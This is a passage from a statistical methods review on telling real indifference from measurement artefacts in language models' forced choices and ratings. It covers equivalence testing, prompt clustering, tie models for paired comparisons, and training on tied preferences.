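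The comparison also changed how the two Claude models were accessed. Switching from Anthropic's subscription software to its programming interface, with reasoning off in both cases, caused most of the shift in their average split. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus used it on only 17.6% of prompts. In a separate test, adding a system prompt written for an AI agent changed both models' choices. Won and colleagues therefore don't treat the answers with reasoning as the models' true preferences, and the models may have different preferences under different conditions.

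Refusals can also look like position bias. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 answers, but the researchers' first program counted a stray "A" or "B" in the text as a choice, which made the dilemma look locked. Accepting only answers that began with one of the letters removed the error.

### Comparisons with third options

A third option can reveal a preference that a strong position effect hides. Suppose the position effect b is 3 and a model values A more than B by 1. Direct choices between A and B split 51:49. If another option C is worth 3.5 less than A and 2.5 less than B, then in order-balanced choices A beats C about 85% of the time and B beats C about 65% of the time, a difference that is easy to detect.

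This works because the gap between each option and C is close to the position effect. When C comes first, its advantage from position roughly cancels its lower value, so small differences between A and B again affect the choice. A third option that is much better or much worse than both would win or lose almost every time and reveal little about how A and B differ. Using several third options that cover a wide range of values works best.

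This can work with real data. Gemma 3 4B picked the same text in both orders in only 22% of pairs when judging readability and 34% when judging essays. Yet when *Pair Difficulty Matters* combined all its choices in a Bradley-Terry model, the rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.68 for readability and 0.67 for essays. The other five judges reached 0.69 to 0.83 for readability and 0.67 to 0.74 for essays. Most of Gemma's direct comparisons between similar texts were uninformative, but its comparisons with very different texts still put the similar ones in a useful order.

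In the same study, the researchers counted a pair of essays as a tie if the judge's choice changed when the essays' order was swapped. Depending on the judge, in 3.6% to 29.3% of all triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C had a clear winner. If A beats C and B only ties with C, then A and B are probably not equal in value, although noise can produce some of these patterns when each pair has only one answer per order.

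## Statistical tests for a single pair

An even split over repeated forced choices can mean that a model is indifferent, or only that the researcher asked too few times to detect a preference. To tell which, the researcher needs a test that can support a claim of near-equality, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

### Why finding no difference isn't enough

Suppose a model picks x over y in five of ten order-balanced choices. An indifferent model would produce this split 25% of the time, and a model that picks x 60% of the time would produce it 20% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of indifference. The 90% confidence interval for the rate of picking x, which covers the rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 24% to 76%.

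A significance test would not detect a difference here, but with ten choices it seldom does. Even if the model's true rate were 70%, the result would not be significant about 85% of the time. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls inferring "no difference" from "not significant" one of the most widespread misreadings in science. In an example from LLM research, Yagubyan's tests of the average ratings gave p-values of 0.83 and 0.13, and the paper then describes the quality differences as non-existent, which neither value supports.

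Adding a power calculation doesn't solve the problem. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, examined how drug companies showed that a generic drug matched the original. Many accepted equivalence if a study found no significant difference and had an estimated 80% chance of detecting one large enough to matter. In Schuirmann's example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable. A measured difference of 10 with a standard error of 6 passes. The same difference with a standard error of 2 fails because it is significantly different from zero, even though the more precise estimate is better evidence that the true difference is within 20 units.

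### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher sets a margin, meaning the range of differences too small to matter, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference lies outside it. For a forced choice with a margin of 40% to 60%, Schuirmann's *two one-sided tests* work as follows:

1. Test the hypothesis that the model's true rate of picking x is 40% or less.
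2. Test the hypothesis that it is 60% or more.
3. Conclude that the options are equivalent only if the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level.

This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In Schuirmann's example, this procedure accepts the precise study and rejects the imprecise one.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends running the ordinary test alongside the equivalence test. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes, and the table shows one example of each for the 40–60% margin. It uses the 90% interval to test equivalence and the 95% interval to test whether the rate differs from one half.

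| x wins | 90% interval | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24–76% | 19–81% | Undecided |
| 108 of 216 | 44–56% | 43–57% | Equivalent |
| 151 of 216 | 65–75% | 64–76% | Different |
| 1,100 of 2,000 | 53–57% | 53–57% | Different, but equivalent within the margin |

The last outcome is common in large samples. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how accurately 12 models solved a set of puzzles in English and in Korean. Four models' accuracy differed detectably between the languages, by up to 4.8 percentage points, yet all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. In a forced choice, such a result would mean that the model has a slight preference, so it is not strictly indifferent. No number of choices can show that a rate is exactly one half, so a claim of indifference always needs a margin.

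The Bayesian counterpart of the margin is the *region of practical equivalence* (ROPE), which John Kruschke describes in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018). The researcher starts with a prior distribution over the possible rates, updates it with the observed choices, and finds the 95% most credible values. If all of them lie inside the region, the researcher accepts equality for practical purposes. If all of them lie outside, the researcher rejects equality. Otherwise, the question stays open.

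If the region is 40% to 60% and the prior treats all rates as equally likely, five wins in ten are inconclusive, because the credible values run from 23% to 77%. The probability that the rate lies inside the region rises from 20% before any data to about 51% after these results.

### How many choices it takes

With an exact even split, the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.5/√n on either side of one half, so it first fits inside 40–60% at 68 choices. (Kruschke's rule needs 94 because it uses a 95% interval.) At 68 choices, only a 34–34 split passes, and a perfectly indifferent model produces that split in only about 10% of runs. A test planned with 68 choices would therefore usually fail to confirm indifference even when it is real.

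To pass 80% of the time when the true rate is one half, the researcher needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2 \times 0.25}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 215$$

where m is the distance from one half to the edge of the margin, α is the 5% error rate of each test, and β is the 20% chance of failing. In practice that means 108 choices in each order, and the model passes if x wins between 99 and 117 of the 216.

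Lakens's formula uses β/2 because an indifferent model can miss the margin on either side. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses β instead, which would give 155 choices here and an actual chance of passing of about 60%, not 80%. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small by more than a quarter.

The cost rises with the square of the precision, so halving the margin takes four times as many choices:

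| Margin | Choices for an exact even split to pass | Choices for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 45–55% | 271 | 857 |
| 40–60% | 68 | 215 |
| 35–65% | 31 | 96 |

These figures assume perfect indifference. If the true rate is 55%, which is still inside the 40–60% margin, an 80% chance of passing takes about 610 choices.

Failing an equivalence test is therefore weak evidence of a preference, because tests on small samples often fail even when there is no real difference. *AltRA-Test* (2026) compares an LLM's labels with those of human annotators. In its simulations, when the LLM and the humans were equally reliable, the equivalence test passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

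### Choosing the margin

In Thurstone's model, a rate of 60% corresponds to a latent gap of about 0.25 standard deviations of the comparison noise, because Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. A margin of 40% to 60% therefore allows gaps of up to about that size in either direction. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rate of 60% means that one option has 1.5 times the worth of the other.

The value gap this represents depends on the noise. A gap that makes one model pick x 84% of the time would make a model with four times the noise pick x just under 60% of the time. The noisier model would then count as indifferent even though the gap is the same for both.

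Position bias also widens the margin. If being listed first gives an option an advantage of two standard deviations of the noise, an order-balanced rate of 60% corresponds to a latent gap of about 1.16 instead of 0.25. A model that always picks the first option passes the equivalence test however large the gap is, so the position effect needs checking before the test is run.

A margin in rating points seems simpler, and some researchers use one. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared subjective ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The average difference was 0.115 points, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.229, and the paper reported that the systems were equivalent.

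For derived preferences, using such a margin assumes what the test is meant to establish. If the scale is compressed, a small difference in ratings can correspond to a large difference in value. Suppose a model's ratings average 9.0 for x and 9.1 for y, and repeated ratings of the same option have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in Yagubyan's data. With 100 ratings of each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so the pair passes the test with a margin of 0.25 points. Yet the model may pick y in 95% of direct choices. That rate implies a latent gap of 1.64 standard deviations of the comparison noise, more than six times what the 40–60% margin allows.

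Yagubyan's results may include such cases, since the answers had similar average ratings but the verdicts on many questions were almost unanimous. It's unclear whether these verdicts were stable preferences between answers, because the paper uses "A" both for one model's answer and for whichever answer came first.

Schuirmann leaves the choice of margin to experts in the subject, not to the statistician. Lakens suggests that, without any better guide, researchers can use the smallest effect that their sample could reliably detect. Kruschke objects that a drug doesn't become more equivalent to another because someone tested it on fewer people. The objection seems right for language models. With 20 choices, Lakens's suggestion gives a margin of about 17% to 83%, so a model that picks x 80% of the time could count as indifferent.

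Tomek and colleagues give an example of a better way to choose the margin. If acid could explain a muscle's fatigue only by changing its pH by about 0.3, then showing that the change is smaller than 0.1 rules that explanation out. For a tied pair, the explanation to rule out is that the rating scale is too coarse to show a real preference, and the researcher can estimate how large a gap the scale would hide. Suppose options rated one point apart split about 84 to 16 in direct choices, which corresponds to a gap of one standard deviation of the noise in those choices. If latent values are evenly spread and the ratings have little noise, options that tie by rounding are on average a third as far apart, which implies a split of about 63 to 37. A margin of 40–60% would then exclude the typical hidden gap, but not smaller ones. If options one point apart split only 65 to 35, the typical hidden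 gap would produce a split of 55 to 45, and the margin would have to be much narrower.

The researcher has to state the margin before seeing the data. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found that none had a margin stated in advance. Researchers can instead report the narrowest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a test of what models can report about their own computation. For 108 wins in 216 choices, that margin is about 44% to 56%. Readers can then decide whether it is narrow enough.

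### What counts as a trial

The figure of 215 assumes independent trials. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one prompt, each in a new conversation, may be independent draws from the model's answers to that prompt under those settings, but they don't resemble answers from different people. They measure how much the answer varies between samples, not how it would change with the wording.

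A result from one prompt may well not hold for another. When Yagubyan replaced the judging prompt with one of similar meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be sampling noise, and the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

The remedy is to write many versions of the question and treat each version as a *cluster*, a group of answers that share a source of variation. Suppose a researcher uses ten wordings and collects 100 order-balanced answers to each. The model picks x 80% of the time under five wordings and 20% under the other five, so x wins 500 of 1,000 choices. Treating all the answers as independent gives a 90% interval of 47% to 53%, which easily passes the test. If the researcher instead computes one rate per wording and uses those ten rates as the data, the interval widens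 to 32% to 68%, and the test fails.

Even the clustered test checks only the average over wordings. With 100 wordings that behave in the same way, its interval would shrink to about 45% to 55% and pass, although the model has a clear preference under every wording. Singh found similar cancellation between compressed models and their originals. In 128 of 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right. Researchers should therefore report how much the rate varies between wordings alongside the average. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) does this with mixed-effects models, which estimate variation due to the prompt separately from variation between repeated answers.

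Clustering also changes the sample size. If each of several wordings has m answers, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same wording, then n answers contain as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. Its 8,830 responses were therefore worth about 1,716 independent ones, and its published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

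Those prompts asked about different things, so the correlation between rewordings of one question may be quite different. But if it were also 0.171, even unlimited answers to 20 wordings would count as only about 117 independent choices (20/0.171). More wordings help much more than more answers per wording. Reaching 215 would take 55 wordings with ten answers each, and at least 37 even with unlimited answers.

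Answers from the same model also form a cluster. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that results from a handful of models apply only to those models, however many answers each one gives.

Repeating a prompt at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling, adds no information about the model's preference. The model should give the same answer each time, so 200 repeats count as one observation. Any differences probably reflect technical variation in the provider's service. Yagubyan's minimum standard of ten trials at temperature zero, with the two options in random order, would therefore mostly produce copies of two answers, one for each order.

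Such repeats can make a result look stronger than it is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found two experimental conditions equivalent within 5 percentage points from three runs. As the paper acknowledges, the runs differed only through server variation, so their close agreement is little evidence of how the result would vary with new data.

If the model answers without reasoning first and the interface returns token probabilities, the researcher can read the choice rate for each prompt directly from them. This removes sampling noise, so only the different wordings count as trials.

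### Testing many pairs

Each equivalence test has up to a 5% chance of passing a pair whose true rate is at or beyond the edge of the margin. If a researcher tests 50 independent pairs that all lie exactly at the edge, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 pairs, each test then has to reach the 0.1% level, which raises the number of choices needed per pair from 215 to about 480.

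Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and often more lenient. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/50, the second with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *An equivalence test between features lists*, which compares lists of genes, uses Holm's method for up to several tens of comparisons. For very large numbers of comparisons, it suggests controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the pairs that pass.

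A smaller correction can be enough when the researcher compares every pair within a set of options. *A More Powerful Familywise Error Control Procedure for Evaluating Mean Equivalence* (Davidson and Cribbie, 2020) uses the fact that only pairs slightly outside the margin are likely to pass by mistake, and not all pairs can be in that position at once. Ten options form 45 pairs, but at most 25 can be at the edge, which happens when the options form two groups of five, one margin apart. Dividing the 5% by 25 is therefore enough. For k options, the maximum is k²/4. This requires every option to have a fixed place on one scale. That is true of average ratings, but direct choices can form cycles, so Holm's method over all 45 pairs is safer for them.

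A claim that *all* the pairs are equivalent needs no correction for multiple testing, because it fails if any one pair fails its test. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, describe this rule for generic drugs, which have to match the original on several measures, each with its own uncorrected 90% interval. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) made this type of claim about eight models and tested all 28 pairs at the 5% level. However, requiring every pair to pass makes it easy to miss real indifference. If indifference is real in all of ten pairs and each independently has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 11% of the time.

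Counting the pairs tested can miss some multiple testing. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that LLM data are so cheap that researchers can easily try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers. A researcher who keeps collecting choices from the model until the interval fits inside the margin has also run many tests, and will wrongly find equivalence more often than the stated error rate. The equivalence test should also exclude the choices that first made a pair look tied, because the researcher picked the pair for their even split.

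## Models that estimate indifference across many pairs

An equivalence test needs hundreds of choices for a single pair. Estimating what share of many tied pairs reflect indifference takes far fewer choices per pair, because a researcher can analyse all the pairs together.

### Hidden preferences among tied pairs

Suppose a model's separate ratings tie for 200 pairs, and a researcher collects ten independent, order-balanced forced choices on each. If the model is indifferent and picks at random, the chance that a pair splits 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, in either direction, is

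$$\frac{2 \times (10 + 1)}{2^{10}} = \frac{22}{1024} \approx 2.1\%$$

so about 4 of the 200 pairs should be this lopsided. Suppose that 80 are. Let h be the share of pairs that hide a preference. At most, every one of these is lopsided, while the other pairs are lopsided 2.1% of the time, so

$$0.40 \le h + 0.0215\,(1-h)$$

which means that h is at least 0.387. About 39% or more of the ties hide a preference. Allowing for chance in the count of 80, the limit is about 33% with 95% confidence.

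The true share is probably higher, because a preferred option doesn't always win nine times in ten. If the preferred option wins 90% of choices, only 74% of the pairs with a hidden preference are lopsided, and the estimate rises to 53%. If it wins 80%, only about 75 pairs would be lopsided even if 200 had a hidden preference.

Counting lopsided pairs is a poor way to detect mild preferences. If the model picked one option 60% of the time in every pair, about 10 of 200 pairs would be lopsided, not far above the 4 expected under indifference. A more sensitive measure is the squared difference between one option's number of wins and five, averaged over all pairs. This average is 2.5 under indifference and 3.4 if every pair has a 60:40 preference. The difference is easy to see with 200 pairs because the standard error is only about 0.24.

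Position bias can't produce the extra lopsided pairs, but it can make the test miss some preferences. The ten choices on each pair should use different wordings, so that a preference specific to one wording doesn't make the pair lopsided.

The test also checks an assumption behind some training methods. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) treats ordinary preference data as if people had picked at random whenever two responses tied. That may be roughly true for the ties the paper considers, which are those people would declare if they could. It fails for the score ties in Landesberg's study, where GPT-5's direct choices were far from random.

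### Two models of ties in direct choices

When a direct choice allows the answer "equal", the Bradley-Terry model needs a probability for that answer. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, sets out the two standard ways to add one. Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, uses a threshold parameter ν, which is greater than 1:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{\pi_x}{\pi_x + \nu\pi_y}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_x\pi_y}{(\pi_x+\nu\pi_y)(\nu\pi_x+\pi_y)}$$

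Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probabilities of a win for x, a win for y and a tie proportional to

$$\pi_x \;:\; \pi_y \;:\; \delta\sqrt{\pi_x\pi_y}$$

In this example, x has four times the worth of y, with ν = 2 and δ = 1. At these values of ν and δ, both models predict a tie one third of the time between options of equal worth, since (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) and δ/(2 + δ) both equal 1/3.

| Outcome | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
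|---|---|---|
| x wins | 4/(4 + 2) = 67% | 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 57% |
| y wins | 1/(8 + 1) = 11% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Tie | 22% | 2/7 = 29% |
| x's share of untied choices | 86% | 80% |

Under Davidson's model, x wins 80% of the untied choices, the same share as in the Bradley-Terry model, which has no ties. Under Rao and Kupper's model, leaving out the ties makes the preference for x look stronger than the worths imply.

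The Rao-Kupper formula can be read as a model of limited resolution. Hunter explains that it describes a judge who estimates the difference in log worth with some error and declares a tie if the estimated difference is smaller than ln ν, here about 0.69. Davidson's formula comes from an assumption about probabilities and doesn't describe how a judge arrives at a tie.

Neither model has a separate state for exactly equal options, and the cause of the ties can't be inferred from the fitted tie parameter. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) shows that fitting Davidson's model by maximum likelihood makes the expected total number of ties equal the observed total. This holds whether the ties come from indifference, poor resolution or a trained habit of answering "equal", so a large δ means only that ties are common.

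Both models also assume that the tie rate depends on the gap between two options, not on how good they both are. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, drops this assumption for chess, where draws may be more likely between strong players. Ratings of language models' answers could need a similar correction, because ratings crowd together at the top of the scale and good answers therefore tie more often.

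### Draws between chatbots

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted both tie models to 1,374,996 votes from Chatbot Arena. The votes compared 129 chatbots, and 20.4% were ties. A single tie parameter predicted these ties poorly, so they gave each pair of chatbots its own. To limit the number of parameters, they built each pair's parameter from contributions, or "factors", of the two chatbots.

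The table shows the results for the Rao-Kupper model. Errors are measured in ties per pair of chatbots, with frequently compared pairs counting more. The last two columns can't be compared with each other because the held-out data set is smaller.

| Version | Parameters | Error on fitted data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Ten factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
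| Twenty factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The paper reports that the new models reduce errors by two orders of magnitude, but only on the data used to fit them. On held-out votes, ten factors roughly halve the error and twenty bring almost no improvement.

The gain from ten factors is good evidence that some pairs of chatbots tie more often than their gap in strength predicts, but it doesn't show that voters were indifferent between the chatbots' answers. A tie parameter that varies by pair can reflect any cause of ties, such as two chatbots writing in the same style or refusing the same requests. If every pair had its own gap and its own tie parameter, the model would fit any tie rate exactly and couldn't rule out any explanation.

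Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that draws reveal more about the question than about the chatbots. They tested four rating systems on three datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. These systems update both chatbots' ratings after each vote, and a draw normally pulls the ratings together. Skipping the updates for draws improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system. For Elo ratings on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.94% to 45.03%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

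Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the chatbots' ratings hardly mattered. Draws were slightly rarer only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96.

But Davidson's model predicts a weak effect too. If equal chatbots draw 35% of the time, the model predicts draws in 34% of votes at a gap of 100 Elo points and 32% at 200 points, where the stronger chatbot wins 76% of the untied votes. So the gap could affect draws as the model assumes, and the effect would still be hard to see in single votes. The relationship is clearer when researchers average many votes for each pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) did this for Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 untied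 votes and found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of preference.

A user may be indifferent between two answers even when one chatbot is stronger than the other. For example, both chatbots may answer an easy question correctly, leaving the user no reason to prefer either answer. Tang and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with many draws being real indifference between answers. They don't establish this, because users never had to choose between the answers they had called equal.

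Votes counted as draws can also reflect different judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of about 1.8 million votes, counts both ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each chatbot. This makes little difference to the ratings, which correlate at 0.999 with ratings based on untied votes alone. But a user who rejects both answers may still think one is worse, so a study of indifference should count the two kinds of vote separately.

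### A joint model of ratings and choices

Tie models for direct choices can't explain why separate ratings tie. A joint model can help, because it uses the same latent values to predict both. A researcher can build one in five steps:

1. *Latent values.* Give each option i a latent value θ.
2. *Ratings.* Assume that each rating starts from an impression, equal to θ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_r. *Cutpoints* c divide the latent scale into intervals, one for each score, and the score is the interval that contains the impression.
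3. *Choices.* Use the same values to predict forced choices, with noise σ_c and a position effect b.
4. *Exact equality.* Assume that a share λ of the pairs have exactly the same latent value, and that the gaps in the other pairs follow a normal distribution.
5. *Comparison.* Fit everything together, then compare the observed number of rating ties with the number the cutpoints would produce if λ were zero.

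In formulas, steps 2 and 3 are

$$P(\text{rating}_i = k) = \Phi\left(\frac{c_k-\theta_i}{\sigma_r}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{c_{k-1}-\theta_i}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

$$P(x \succ y \mid x \text{ first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta_x-\theta_y+b}{\sigma_c}\right)$$

with the lowest cutpoint at minus infinity and the highest at infinity. If "equal" is an allowed answer, the choices need a threshold as well. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the usual one, where a comparison is a tie if the noisy difference lies between −γ and γ. The fourth step is simplest if each option appears in only one pair. Otherwise the model has to respect the fact that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C.

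Suppose that each score covers an interval of width 1, the gaps in unequal pairs have a standard deviation of 1, and the ratings have no noise. The cutpoints alone then produce ties in 37% of pairs. If the observed tie rate is 55%, the share of equal pairs follows from

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda) \times 0.37 = 0.55$$

which gives λ ≈ 0.29. Equal pairs then make up about half of the ties, and the coarse scale accounts for the rest.

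This estimate is sensitive to noise in the ratings. If σ_r is 0.2, equal options tie only 77% of the time, so more pairs must be equal to produce the same tie rate, and λ rises to 0.46. The researcher therefore needs repeated ratings of each option to measure the noise.

Each judge also needs its own cutpoints. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people rated items and also compared the same items directly. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their tie rates in direct comparisons ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Pooling such annotators would confuse differences between items with differences in how people use the scale. Two language models, or one model under two prompts, could differ just as much.

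The ratings and choices should come from different prompts. In *SAM Audio* (2025), people rated two audio outputs side by side and also said which they preferred. Adding the preference question increased the average difference between the ratings by about 0.15 points. Such ratings are useful for comparing systems, but they don't show how many ties separate ratings would produce.

### Why ratings alone aren't enough

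The gap formula assumes no noise. It implies that when pairs have gaps smaller than the interval width w, their tie rate depends only on their average gap. Those that don't tie all differ by one point, so the sizes of the rating differences add no information.

If every pair in a set of 100 has a gap of 0.4w, the set should produce 60 ties and 40 one-point differences. A set in which 50 pairs have no gap and 50 have a gap of 0.8w should produce the same counts, although half of its pairs are exactly equal and none in the first set are. A statistical model fitted to ratings alone may still return an estimate of λ, but that estimate comes from the assumed shape of the distribution of gaps.

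A researcher can use direct choices to tell the sets apart. Suppose 0.4w is one standard deviation of the choice noise, there is no position effect, and the researcher collects ten order-balanced choices on each tied pair. In the first set, the better option wins 84% of choices, so about 31 of the 60 tied pairs should split at least 9 to 1. In the second set, 50 of the 60 tied pairs are equal, so only about 11 of the 60 should split that far.

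Repeated ratings can also help, but only if they vary enough to cross a cutpoint. Suppose the interval for 8 has width w, one option lies in the middle of it, another lies 0.2w higher, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1w. The higher option gets a 9 only about once in 740 ratings, and the other almost never does. In a direct choice with independent noise of the same size on each option, the model picks the higher one 92% of the time.

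Other data can help locate the cutpoints. A second scale with different cutpoints can separate options that share a score on the first. Options with a known order, such as sums of money, show how wide a range of values one score covers. If every sum from £8 to £14 gets an 8, two other options that both get an 8 may well differ in value.

Choices alone can't show the size of a gap between two options, since a large gap with a lot of noise can produce the same split as a small gap with little noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds the same problem in human labels of preference strength, where a stronger label can reflect either a larger gap or less noise. Noise is less of a problem for identifying equality, because a gap of zero gives an even split however much noise there is.

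In practice, λ estimates the share of pairs whose gaps are too small to detect with the data, so the estimate needs a stated margin, as an equivalence test does. Choices can split evenly when the options are incomparable or when the data mix opposed orderings, and the model would count those pairs as equal too.

### Excess middle answers in surveys

Survey researchers use a similar model for people who answer "neither agree nor disagree". Bagozzi and Mukherjee (2012), in *A Mixture Model for Middle-category Inflation in Ordered Survey Responses*, start from evidence that people who know little about an issue often pick the middle answer to save face, even when they could answer "don't know". Their model adds a share s of such answers to the number that cutpoints on an attitude scale would produce:

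$$P(\text{middle}) = s + (1-s)\,P_{\text{cutpoints}}(\text{middle})$$

If the cutpoints predict 20% middle answers and 44% of people give one, s is 0.30. In simulations with face-saving answers, this approach gave less biased estimates than an ordinary model with cutpoints alone.

The calculation is the same as for λ, but the interpretation is nearly the opposite. Bagozzi and Mukherjee treat the excess as answers that don't express a neutral attitude, whereas in the joint model excess ties count as evidence of equal value. The calculation alone can't show which interpretation is right. For a language model, the excess could be indifference or trained neutrality, and the small-improvement test could help distinguish the two.

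Tijmstra, Bolsinova and Jeon (2017) propose a more flexible survey model, in which two classes of respondents can use the neutral category differently. In a similar model for language models, a midpoint rating could represent a real position on the scale for some topics and a non-answer for others.

### Training on ties

Ties also matter when developers train language models on preferences. Standard methods learn from pairs in which one answer is marked as better, so labelers have to pick a winner even when they see no difference.

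*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) lets labelers declare ties and uses those ties in training. Labels collected this way from small language models led to better results than forced choices by larger models or human experts. The paper attributes the ties to the labeler's resolution limit. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes tied preferences as legitimate indifference or equal valuation, but adds that some options are incomparable.

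Better training results don't settle this disagreement. If a labeler can't detect a difference between two answers, a forced choice adds noise whether or not a difference exists, and a tie label removes that noise in both cases. The ICML result is good evidence that some forced choices carry little information, but not that the tied answers were equally good.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas into direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method. DPO normally widens the gap between the implied rewards of the better and the worse answer. In the new versions, when a pair is labelled as a tie, training pushes the two rewards closer together. In translation and summarization, adding tied pairs made the results worse with ordinary DPO but not with the new versions.

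*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether each pair is a tie. The paper tests this by replacing up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose existing scores were exactly equal. This is a reasonable test of whether the method handles tied scores, but it assumes that equal scores mean no preference. If a coarse scale produced some of those ties, the method would learn to ignore real differences.

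Training on ties may also create indifference. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that ordinary preference training teaches a model to value every feature that correlates with quality in the training data, and they propose tie training as a remedy. For example, labelling equally good long and short answers as tied could teach the model not to favour length. If the model later rates two such answers equally and chooses each equally often, it may really be indifferent to length, even if the labellers only missed a difference that mattered.
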